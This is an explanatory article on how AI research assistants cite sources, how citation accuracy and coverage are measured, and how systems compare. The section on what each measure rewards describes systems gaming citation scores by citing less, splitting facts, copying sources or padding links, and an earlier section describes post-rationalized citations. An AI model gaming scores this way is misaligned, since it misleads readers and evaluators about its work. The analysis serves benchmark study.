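# Citation accuracy versus breadth of sources in AI research assistants

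## What is a citation in an AI research report, and how can it fail?

An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question in ordinary language, searches the web or a library of papers, and writes an answer with sources attached. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. The most ambitious assistants, called deep research systems, plan how to answer the question, run many searches, read pages and write a long cited report. OpenAI announced one in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and told users to expect a report drawn from hundreds of online sources after 5 to 30 minutes. Google, Perplexity and Anthropic offer similar products.

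A citation in an AI research report is usually a web link attached to a sentence so that readers can check it. Few people will redo half an hour of browsing, but most can open one link and look for one number, so much of the trust a report deserves depends on what they would find there.

### How the report gets written

*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work of an AI research assistant into planning, information gathering, memory and writing. If a user asks whether protected bike lanes make cycling safer, the system first splits this into smaller questions. It can write them all at once and search for the answers in parallel, which is fast, but then the questions can't build on what the searches find. Or it can use each answer to shape the next question, which suits this case better because the system has to know which cities built lanes before it can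 look up their injury figures.

The system then runs a search, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and opens some of the pages. OpenAI published sample logs of this stage that look a lot like a person's browsing history. The system searches, opens a page, infers that the site may be blocking access, considers a cached copy, and searches again with narrower terms. As material piles up, the system condenses it into notes, and at the end it writes the report.

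*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, a paper from July 2026, formally describes deep research as a loop that updates a "research state", which holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate drafts. At each step the system picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyze, synthesize) and updates the state with the result. After the last step it writes the report from the state. This differs from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where a program fetches a few passages and the model answers from them directly. In deep research, the model that writes the final text may never see the original page, because it works from notes and sometimes from notes on other notes.

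Many systems also split the work among several models, or several copies of one, called agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a "searcher" compresses what the search engine found, a "researcher" turns that into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this arrangement to a game of telephone. For example, MS-Agent's searcher summarizes one page at a time and cuts off anything past 50,000 characters, so a figure in the appendix of a long PDF may never get into the notes. AI-Q's search service writes a single answer from the top three results, so a sentence can combine material from three pages before any agent has attached a link to it.

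### Where the link comes from

The simplest design keeps each link with its text. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one such system, in which agents read pages and return short snippets, each with an identifier in square brackets. The software later inserts the citations and builds the reference list. A program that copies addresses from its own search log is unlikely to invent one, but it can still pair the wrong identifier with a sentence or lose the identifier. MS-Agent's agents cite internal notes by code, and Hirsch and colleagues found final reports with a note's code, which is useless to a reader, in place of the link.

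A model can also write a reference from memory, without opening a page. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, calls this parametric attribution, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model produces an address or a title because it resembles the ones in its training text, and the source may be a real and famous paper or may not exist. Even a model with a search tool can cite an address it never visited, unless software compares the links in the report with the list of pages the system fetched.

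The remaining option is to write first and cite later. A second step finds a source for each sentence in the finished draft, either by running new searches or by tracing the sentence back to material the model already had. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) treats whether to cite during writing or afterward as the main choice facing a designer. Citing in one pass takes less computation, though *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it depends on how precisely the model follows its formatting instructions. Commercial systems can mix these methods. Anthropic's published architecture for its Research feature, as shown in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, has search subagents and a separate citation subagent.

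### One sentence and its possible faults

Suppose the report on bike lanes contains this sentence, with a link to a source: "Protected lanes cut cyclist injuries in Port Arden by 34 percent between 2015 and 2020." Port Arden and its figure are invented. The sentence and its link form a statement-source pair, the unit that most evaluations count.

The link may fail because the page never existed. The address starts with the real domain of the city's transport department and continues with a plausible folder and file name, but the server returns an error. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suspect that models blend the patterns of addresses they have retrieved, but could not confirm this without access to the systems' internals. They call a link hallucinated if it fails to open and the Wayback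 Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy from any date. This test wrongly counts a link as hallucinated if the page was real but vanished before anyone archived it. Some sites also block automated visitors but not human ones, so Rao and colleagues did not count "forbidden" responses as failures.

If the archive does have a copy, the link is stale, perhaps because the city rebuilt its website and the injury report moved. A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated index, and the reader can still recover the text from the archive. A hallucinated link leads to the same error page, but there is no text to recover because the page never existed.

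A citation's link may open a page that shares words with the claim but covers a different subject, such as bike rental prices in Port Arden. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document on Berlin's nightlife.

A fault is harder to catch when the cited page is on the right topic but does not support the statement. The link may open the city's injury statistics, but the 34 percent figure covers all road users, or the page reports a fall in cyclist injuries without giving a percentage. To assess support, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of test questions for these systems, uses a yes-or-no judgment of whether the text of the cited page provides sufficient evidence for the statement.

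A yes-or-no verdict on whether a source supports a claim doesn't show why a citation failed. Hirsch and colleagues traced one sentence in which AI-Q described a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC and added that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release supports the $1 billion figure but doesn't contain the percentage, which came from other documents whose links the researcher agent left out. They found a worse failure in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. A reader who clicks the link can't tell whether a figure came from another source or was made up.

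Now suppose the page does contain the sentence, including the figure, but is a bicycle shop's blog that doesn't say where the number came from. The pair counts as supported, but the citation is still poor because the shop is in no position to establish the city's injury rate. OpenAI warned at launch that its system may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumors.

The sentence may also have no link at all. Hirsch and colleagues found a researcher's note that quoted and linked to Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders, but the orchestrator dropped the link when it paraphrased the note. In other cases the note had no source, and the orchestrator used it anyway. A specific figure needs a citation, though a transition or a summary of what has already been sourced doesn't. Counting an answer's links won't reveal that one is missing. Wallat and colleagues show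 an answer to the question of how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. It has five citations, attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", which is what the user asked about.

Last, the report may leave out a source that would have changed the conclusion. Suppose a university team found that injuries in Port Arden fell just as much on streets without protected lanes, but the report never mentions it. Every link opens, every cited page supports its sentence, and the sources are excellent, but the reader is still misled. FutureSearch, which evaluated OpenAI's tool after its release, called this "misinformation by omission" and considered incomplete research particularly dangerous when it looks complete. A reader can find all the other faults by checking the report and its links, but finding this one requires knowing what other sources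 exist.

### Support without use

A cited source may also support a statement that the model did not take from it, a fault the reader cannot detect even in principle.

Any large model can name the capital of Germany without help. If it is given a document that also names Berlin, it may write the answer from memory, then look for a passage that agrees and cite that. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. The text is identical whether a correct citation is faithful or post-rationalized. By this definition, citations added after the draft are always unfaithful, because they come from a later search that played no part in producing the answer.

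To see whether this happens in a model that cites as it writes, the researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The model answered real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked again. A model that cites the passage it got its information from should not cite the altered one. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but never cited, and 55% when it was one the model had previously cited for something else.

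Those results are good evidence that post-rationalization occurs, but weak evidence about how often it occurs in a long report. The passages with high rates were already on topic, so the pasted phrase may have looked like real evidence. The test also assumes that adding text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which Wallat and colleagues concede they did not verify. It covered only one model, from 2024, and very short answers. Hirsch and colleagues found a probable case of post-rationalization in AI-Q, in a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers will pay for food safety. Parts of the sentence were not in the notes the orchestrator had received, but some of those parts are in the cited study. The model most likely knew the study from training.

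A model may settle on an answer from memory and then search for sources that support it. For a single fact, this matters little if the cited page supports the claim, because the reader can open the link and find the fact there. On a contested question, the model will tend to find sources that agree with its answer, and the report will look as though the evidence led to the conclusion.

### Precision and recall

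People who study search engines have long used two measures for a related problem. Suppose that a library holds exactly ten documents relevant to the bike lane question. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of the ten that the search returned. Here are three searches of different lengths, with invented figures:

| Documents returned | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall |
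|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

Recall can't fall as a list of search results grows, because adding results doesn't remove the relevant documents already found. Precision usually does fall, because a search engine ranks the results most likely to be relevant first. For example, if a library has ten relevant documents, the first five results might include four of them, the next fifteen another four, and the next eighty the last two. Even a perfect engine couldn't return a list of twenty that was more than half relevant, because there are only ten relevant documents to find. But a gain in recall doesn't always reduce precision. If the sixth result is relevant, both measures rise, and a better engine can beat a worse one on both.

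The accuracy of a report's citations resembles precision, which is how Du and colleagues describe it, and the breadth of its sources resembles recall. A report that cites five pages may be right about all five but miss the university study. One that cites a hundred is more likely to include both the study and the bike shop's page.

But the resemblance is loose. A search engine's output is its list of results, whereas a research system can read a hundred pages and cite only the ten that hold up, so reading more doesn't necessarily make its citations worse. Still, every extra page adds text to condense and another link that must stay attached to the right sentence as it passes from agent to agent. Saxena and colleagues did find a tradeoff between coverage and citation correctness, whether the model cited while writing or afterwards. It is unclear how much of that tradeoff comes from the task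 itself and how much from the way people currently build these systems.

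## How are citation accuracy and coverage measured?

A citation score depends on whether researchers count statements, links or sources. Suppose an assistant answers the question about bike lanes in Port Arden with a report that makes ten statements needing a citation. Nine of them have at least one link, and one has none. Five statements have a single link that supports them, and two have a pair of links that each support them. The other two have three links between them, but none of the linked pages contains the evidence. Seven of the ten statements are therefore supported, as are nine of the twelve statement-source pairs. The twelve links lead to eight different sources.

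### Scoring each statement

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark that scores citations automatically. Many later papers use its two citation measures. ALCE has 3,000 questions from three existing collections. The system being tested answers them from a fixed library of 100-word passages and cites up to three passages for each sentence. A separate model checks whether the cited passages entail the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the passages are.

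Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The bike lane report has a citation recall of 7/10, or 70%, because one statement has no link and two have bad links. Each of these three statements lowers recall by the same amount.

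Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if a text entails statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. A citation c is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage can't support the statement alone
- φ(the other citations of s, s) = 1, so the statement has full support without it

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. In the bike lane report, nine citations score 1, and the three attached to unsupported statements score 0, so precision is 75%.

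The second condition matters when a statement combines two sources. Suppose the report says that cyclist injuries fell from 340 in 2015 to 224 in 2020, and links to the city's report for each year. Neither document has both figures, but ALCE counts both citations as good because removing either one would leave half of the sentence without evidence.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't detect partial support. If the assistant adds a news story that also gives the 2015 figure, the story counts as irrelevant because the two city reports suffice without it. The city's 2015 report then counts as irrelevant too, because the news story could replace it. Adding one harmless link therefore lowers the score from two good citations out of two to one out of three.

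Some researchers merge the two measures into a single score. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports the harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 72% for the bike lane report. A report with 91% precision and 60% recall would also get 72%, even though it has far fewer bad links and many more unsupported statements. Readers need to see the two numbers separately to know which problem to expect.

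### Scoring each link

ALCE assumes short answers and a fixed library. For long reports that cite the open web, Du and colleagues included a procedure called FACT in DeepResearch Bench, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does most of the work:

1. The model reads the report and extracts each factual statement together with the address cited for it.
2. Where several statements cite the same address for exactly the same fact, it keeps only one.
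3. A program fetches the text of each cited page.
4. The model decides whether that text gives sufficient evidence for the statement.

The verdicts feed two measures:

accuracy for one task = supported pairs ÷ all pairs (or 0 if the report has no pairs)

citation accuracy = the average of these accuracies over all tasks

effective citations = supported pairs in all reports ÷ number of tasks

The bike lane report scores 9/12, or 75%, for accuracy and has 9 effective citations.

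Citation accuracy is calculated for each report and then averaged, so a short report counts as much as a long one. If a system answers one question with two citations, both good, and another with a hundred, of which fifty are good, its citation accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. But only 52 of its 102 citations, or 51%, are good. The published percentage therefore describes a typical report, and dividing effective citations by it doesn't give the number of links the system wrote.

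Du and colleagues score a report without citations as zero because they treat it as a failure to provide supported information. The ratio is undefined for such a report, so they could have skipped the task instead. But then a system could provide no citations on every hard question and keep a perfect average.

FACT and ALCE differ in how they score statements that rest on two sources together. FACT checks each link separately, so the sentence about 340 and 224 injuries would probably count as two failures, unless the extraction step split it into one fact per year. This penalises a system for combining evidence, which is much of what people want from a research report.

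They also treat missing citations differently. The bike lane report's uncited statement lowers its citation recall, but FACT doesn't count it, because there is no statement-source pair to judge. It isn't always obvious that a citation is missing, because a sentence may draw a conclusion from an earlier one that has a citation. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, handles this by tracing each claim back to the claims it depends on and checking their citations.

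A citation could also fail because of errors in the evaluator's page-fetching software. According to a copy of the project's code page, *deep research bench*, the page-fetching service may fail on some links or return different text from what the research system retrieved, so FACT scores should be interpreted with caution.

### Comparing the sources with a reference list

Neither ALCE's citation measures nor FACT can detect a missing source, because that requires a list of sources that a good report should cite. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) built such lists from 63 recent papers. It turned each paper's title and abstract into a question and used the paper's own references as the list, which averaged about 18 entries. The agent searched a library containing every listed paper, so a source could be missing only because the search didn't find it or the model didn't cite it.

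Let C be the set of sources a report cites, G the reference list, and R the set of sources the search returned. |C| is the number of sources in C, and C ∩ G is the set of sources in both C and G.

source precision = |C ∩ G| ÷ |C|

source coverage = |C ∩ G| ÷ |G|

Suppose the reference list for the bike lane question has twenty sources, and six of the report's eight sources are on it. Source precision is 6/8, or 75%, and source coverage is 6/20, or 30%. Source precision equals the report's citation accuracy only by coincidence, because a source on the list may not support the sentence that cites it.

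Coverage splits into two factors:

source coverage = retrieval recall × utilization

|C ∩ G| ÷ |G| = (|R ∩ G| ÷ |G|) × (|C ∩ G| ÷ |R ∩ G|)

Retrieval recall is the share of the list that the search found, and utilization is the share of those found sources that the report cited. If the bike lane search found ten of the twenty sources and the report cited six of them, retrieval recall was 50% and utilization was 60%, which multiply to 30% coverage. Another system might find only six sources and cite them all, which would give the same coverage. The first system needs to cite more of what it finds, while the second needs a better search engine. Chaganti's own agent was like the second system.

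To combine accuracy and breadth, Chaganti uses trustworthy coverage, an idea the paper credits to Guan (2026), in *Attribution by Construction*:

trustworthy coverage = (supported cited statements ÷ all cited statements) × source coverage

Seven of the nine cited statements in the bike lane report have support, so the result is 7/9 × 6/20, or 0.23. This calculation also leaves out the uncited statement.

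The product is useful for comparing systems, but it multiplies a share of statements by a share of sources regardless of whether the two overlap. If two of the six listed sources in the bike lane report are attached only to sentences they don't support, the report properly uses only four sources from the list, but its score is still 0.23. A report with perfect support and 23% coverage would also score 0.23, as would one with 46% support and 50% coverage, though the two would read very differently.

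These measures also all depend on the reference list. Chaganti calls the papers' references a proxy that reflects their writers' habits. Citing an excellent source those writers overlooked lowers a report's source precision and adds nothing to its coverage.

Researchers also use "citation recall" to mean different things. Gao and colleagues use it for the share of statements that have full support, while Chaganti uses it for source coverage. The bike lane report has a citation recall of 70% in one sense and 30% in the other, so readers need to check each paper's formula before comparing figures.

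### Checking every source against every statement

An assistant may also find a source that supports a statement but cite one that doesn't. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) detects this by building two matrices for each answer, both with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The citation matrix has a tick wherever the statement cites the source, and the factual support matrix has a tick wherever the source supports the statement, cited or not. An LLM judge fills in the factual support matrix, which took about 80,000 checks.

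For the bike lane report, each grid has ten rows and eight columns. The citation matrix has twelve ticks. Suppose the support matrix has fifteen: nine for the good citations, one where a listed source supports the uncited statement, and five where a source supports a statement that cites other pages. Suppose also that five of the eight sources are enough to support every statement that has any support. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compute eight measures, two of which apply only to debate questions.

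| Measure | Definition | Bike lane report |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question lacks statements for one of the sides | Debate questions only |
| Overconfident answer | Whether it is one-sided and also has the highest confidence score, 5 out of 5 | Debate questions only |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question ÷ all statements | 10/10 |
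| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites ÷ all listed sources | 0/8 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 2/10 |
| Source necessity | Sources needed to support everything that has support ÷ all listed sources | 5/8 |
| Citation accuracy | Ticks in both grids ÷ ticks in the citation matrix | 9/12 |
| Citation thoroughness | Ticks in both grids ÷ ticks in the support matrix | 9/15 |

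(The paper's printed formula for uncited sources gives the cited share, but its worked example uses the definition above.)

Three of the ten statements fail ALCE's recall test, but only two count as unsupported here, because one of the listed sources supports the third, which has no citation. A reader would have to search all eight pages to find that support.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public search assistants and deep research systems 303 questions. A website about contested issues supplied 168 of them, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. The results are for the products as of 27 August 2025, so they predate the strongest current models by more than a year. The table gives the figures for the deep research products, with Copilot in its "Think Deeper" mode.

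| System | Sources per answer | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
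| YouChat ARI | 198.6 | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |

Citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored lower, at 31.4%. Accuracy and thoroughness need to be measured separately. YouChat ARI, for example, cited nearly every source that supported a statement, but also many that didn't.

The citation accuracy column looks more reliable than the one for unsupported statements. For GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 with web search and YouChat ARI, the shares of unsupported statements and relevant statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, and it is unlikely to happen by chance for three systems. Perplexity's results are also hard to explain, because over half of its links were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support from any source. The accuracy column has a discrepancy too, since Gemini's figure is 40.3% in the paper's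 text but 50.3% in its table. The overall range still holds, but small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

The one-sidedness test is a crude check for omissions that doesn't need a reference list. One debate question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an answer that argues only for that position fails, even if its citations are accurate. YouChat ARI gave no one-sided answers, while the other deep research products gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions.

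### Adding ten more citations

Suppose the assistant revises the bike lane report and adds ten links to statements that already had one. Five of the new links support their statements and five don't. No previously unsupported statement becomes supported, but the report now cites three more sources from the reference list.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 9/12 = 75% | 14/22 = 64% |
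| Effective citations | 9 | 14 |
| Citation recall (statements) | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Source coverage | 6/20 = 30% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Trustworthy coverage | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Two of the measures improved a lot, one got worse, and effective citations rose by more than half. The revised report is better for someone collecting leads, who gets five more good ones, but worse for someone who plans to repeat its claims without opening the links, because it has eight bad citations instead of three.

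Accuracy falls here because the new links are less accurate than the old ones. Adding any batch of links that is less than 75% accurate would lower the figure, even if most of the new links were good. Accuracy can therefore drop whether a system has become more informative or has started to pad its answers.

### What each measure rewards

Developers train systems to do well on citations, so it matters what these scores reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes one such project, which uses ALCE's measures to evaluate the results.

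The easiest way to raise citation accuracy is to cite less. If the assistant deletes the three bad links from the original bike lane report, its accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, but the two dubious statements stay in the text with no source. It could also cite only statements like "Port Arden has protected bike lanes", which almost any page on the subject will support. Removing the weak statements along with their links is more honest but loses breadth. When Chaganti tried this on short reports, the share of cited statements that were supported rose from 0.44 to 0.69, and source coverage fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

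The effective citations measure rewards volume. An assistant can split "injuries fell by 34 percent between 2015 and 2020" into three sentences, giving the fall, the percentage and the years separately, and link each to the same page. All three would probably count, because FACT removes only exact repeats of a fact for the same address. A single fact linked to three different pages would probably also count three times. Bad links don't lower the score, since the measure counts only good ones.

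A system can score almost perfectly on ALCE's citation recall and precision by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tested this by using the top search result as the whole answer and citing it as its own source. It scored 99.4% on both measures, against roughly 73% for ChatGPT with the same retriever. The copied passage did badly on fluency, which ALCE also scores, but using only its first two sentences made the answer as fluent as ChatGPT's and still scored 98.7% on both citation measures. The shortened answer did worse on correctness, containing 19% of the known right answers compared with 40% for ChatGPT's responses. ALCE can check correctness this way because its questions come with known answers, which open-ended research questions usually lack.

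A system can raise its source coverage by citing indiscriminately, so the usual remedy is to report precision alongside coverage. Guan tested this on news summaries, using facts whose evidence was spread over two or more articles. A deliberately crude control attached two sources to every statement and found 57% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for a more careful existing method. The control's precision was slightly lower (55% against 61%), but its F1 score was higher (56 against 47). A combined score can therefore favour padding if the gain in recall is large enough. Guan's own system had higher precision and recall than both, so a system can find more of the evidence without padding.

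Trustworthy coverage is harder to inflate because adding bad sources doesn't raise the score. But an assistant that could predict which sources were on the list could still inflate its score by citing each one for a trivial sentence that the source plainly supports.

Two of DeepTRACE's measures conflict when sources repeat each other. If three pages all report the same injury figure, citation thoroughness is highest when the sentence giving the figure links to all three, but source necessity is highest when the answer lists only one. A system can do well on both by listing only one source for each claim, but this removes the independent confirmation that a careful reader might want on a contested figure.

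Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising for the score directly. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In a sample of factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the gain was only 4.6 when people checked the same answers. For a sample of "how" and "why" questions, the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. On the full sets of questions, choosing answers this way did not make them more correct.

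## Do the systems that cite most cite least accurately?

The systems that cite most are sometimes the least accurate, but not as a rule. One of the systems with the most citations in published tests is fairly accurate, and some of the least accurate systems cite only a moderate number of pages. Products that cite more do tend to be somewhat less accurate, but they also differ in their models, search tools and style of report, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the extra citations cause the extra errors.

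### The first search assistants

People have suspected that AI research assistants must sacrifice something else to cite accurately for about as long as these products have existed. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, questions that people had just posted to a Reddit forum, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 judges rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the cited pages with the sentences that cited them.

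On average, citation accuracy was 74.5%, and citation recall, the share of statements with full support, was 51.5%. The four engines differed a lot:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation recall | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

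People found the most accurate engine the least useful and the least accurate one the most useful. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. A sentence copied from a web page is almost certain to match that page, but it may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording, Bing Chat's sentences scored 44 against the pages they cited, while the other engines' sentences scored between 22 and 30.

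Four engines are too few to settle the question. If accuracy and usefulness were unrelated, four engines would still show a correlation this strong about one time in 25, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The copying explanation also depends heavily on Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai copied least yet was the most accurate.

The result is also about usefulness rather than the number of citations. Citation recall comes closest to measuring how freely each engine cited, and it shows no trade-off with accuracy. YouChat often gave no citation, leaving almost nine in ten statements without full support, and it was also the least accurate when it did cite.

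### Accuracy and volume in long reports

DeepResearch Bench allows a more direct comparison because it measures both citation accuracy and effective citations. It has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts wrote them to match the mix of topics in about 44,000 research questions that users had asked a chatbot.

Du and colleagues published their first scores in June 2025 and a revised table in July, after upgrading their evaluation software. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and a third-party summary of that version gives the July figures for Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI. The table shows both sets of scores for some of the systems.

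| System | Accuracy, June | Effective citations, June | Accuracy, July | Effective citations, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.68% | 32.48 | 87.32% | 24.51 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 | 82.63% | 31.20 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 | 73.08% | 8.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 | 78.30% | 165.34 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 | 75.01% | 39.79 |
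| Doubao DeepResearch | not tested | not tested | 52.86% | 52.62 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.36% | 8.35 | 45.19% | 9.39 |

Among the deep research products from Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI, accuracy doesn't consistently fall as the number of effective citations rises. Perplexity's product is the most accurate and has the fewest effective citations, but Gemini's has far more effective citations than OpenAI's and is also slightly more accurate.

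The two tables also show that such scores are unstable. Perplexity's accuracy fell by almost eight points between June and July, nearly as much as the nine-point gap between Perplexity and Gemini in June. Its effective citations hardly changed, while Gemini's rose by half over the same month. It isn't clear how much of the change in scores came from the products and how much from the evaluation software.

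### How good are the extra citations?

When accuracy drops from 90% in one report to 81% in a longer one, the lower figure combines citations that both reports might have had with ones that only the longer report has. Marginal accuracy is the share of supported pairs among only those extra citations.

The published scores don't include the total number of pairs, but dividing effective citations by accuracy gives an estimate:

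estimated pairs = effective citations ÷ citation accuracy

marginal accuracy of B over A = (effective citations of B − effective citations of A) ÷ (estimated pairs of B − estimated pairs of A)

In June 2025, Perplexity had 31.26 ÷ 0.9024, or about 35 pairs per report. Gemini had 111.21 ÷ 0.8144, or about 137. Gemini's reports therefore had about 102 more pairs, of which about 80 had support, so its marginal accuracy over Perplexity was 78%. The same calculation for the other products gives:

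| Comparison | Extra pairs, June | Marginal accuracy, June | Extra pairs, July | Marginal accuracy, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over Perplexity | 102 | 78% | 173 | 77% |
| OpenAI over Perplexity | 18 | 54% | 15 | 56% |
| Doubao over Perplexity | not tested | not tested | 62 | 35% |

Gemini's extra citations were nearly as accurate as its citations overall. In June, it produced about 80 more supported pairs than Perplexity and 22 more unsupported ones. About half of OpenAI's extra citations were unsupported, as were about two thirds of Doubao's. Gemini added by far the most citations with the smallest loss of accuracy, so the number of extra citations doesn't predict how much accuracy falls.

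These figures are approximate because the benchmark averages accuracy over tasks, so the estimate of total pairs is exact only if a system's long reports are, on average, as accurate as its short ones. Any error matters more for small differences than for large ones. If the June estimate for the number of extra pairs were off by five, Gemini's marginal accuracy would be between 75% and 82%, but OpenAI's could be between 42% and 75%. The Gemini figure is therefore fairly reliable, while the OpenAI figure supports little more than the claim that its extra citations were probably less accurate than Perplexity's usual ones.

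"Extra" also refers only to the difference of a hundred links between the two reports' totals. Gemini and Perplexity found different pages and made different statements, so Gemini's errors could be anywhere in its report.

### Systems that break the pattern

In the June scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool beat Perplexity Deep Research on both measures, with 93.68% accuracy and 32.48 effective citations, so it appeared to be a clear exception to any trade-off between them. In the revised July scores, Claude was still more accurate than Perplexity but had about seven fewer effective citations, so it was no longer an exception. The summary of the conference version lists Claude's June figures beside Perplexity's July figures, and Claude leads on both measures there only because the figures come from different rounds of scoring.

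Systems that do badly on both measures are stronger evidence against a simple trade-off. In July, Perplexity's search model Sonar Reasoning Pro had fewer than ten effective citations per report and an accuracy of 45%. Sonar Pro, another Perplexity model, had 16.75 effective citations and an accuracy of 79.72%. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives about 21 pairs per report for both models. They cite about equally often, but their accuracy differs by almost 35 points, so the number of citations doesn't explain Sonar Reasoning Pro's low accuracy.

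A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if they are opposite. For the 15 systems with citation scores in the July table, the rank correlation between accuracy and estimated pairs is about −0.48. This slightly overstates the relation, because the estimate of pairs divides by accuracy, which raises the count for less accurate systems. Using effective citations instead understates the relation and gives −0.39. In the June table, which has 16 systems, the two figures are −0.35 and −0.19.

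Systems that cite more tend to be less accurate, but the tendency is weak, and much of it comes from four OpenAI search models. These models cite only about five or six pairs per report and score between 82% and 90% in the July table. A system that cites so few can stick to the ones that are easiest to support. Among systems in the middle of the range, with roughly 10 to 40 pairs per report, accuracy varies from 45% to 94%.

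Citation accuracy is more strongly related to report quality than to the number of citations, and systems with higher-quality reports tend to cite less accurately. DeepResearch Bench also has an LLM judge compare each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and instruction-following. Across the same 15 systems, the rank correlation between this quality score and citation accuracy is about −0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the most accurate citations in the July table (94.06%) and the lowest quality score. In the conference version, LangChain's open-source research system, running on GPT-5, has a higher quality score than Gemini's product, but only 32.94% of its citations are accurate.

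This resembles what Liu and colleagues found in 2023, with more systems and a different way of judging quality. The citations themselves probably did not affect the judge's scores, because Du and colleagues strip the citation formatting before the judge reads the reports. Copying could again be part of the explanation, since a report that stays close to its sources is easy to support but adds little of its own. The scoring may also make the better reports look less accurate than they are, because checking one link at a time penalises sentences that combine several sources.

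### Links to pages that never existed

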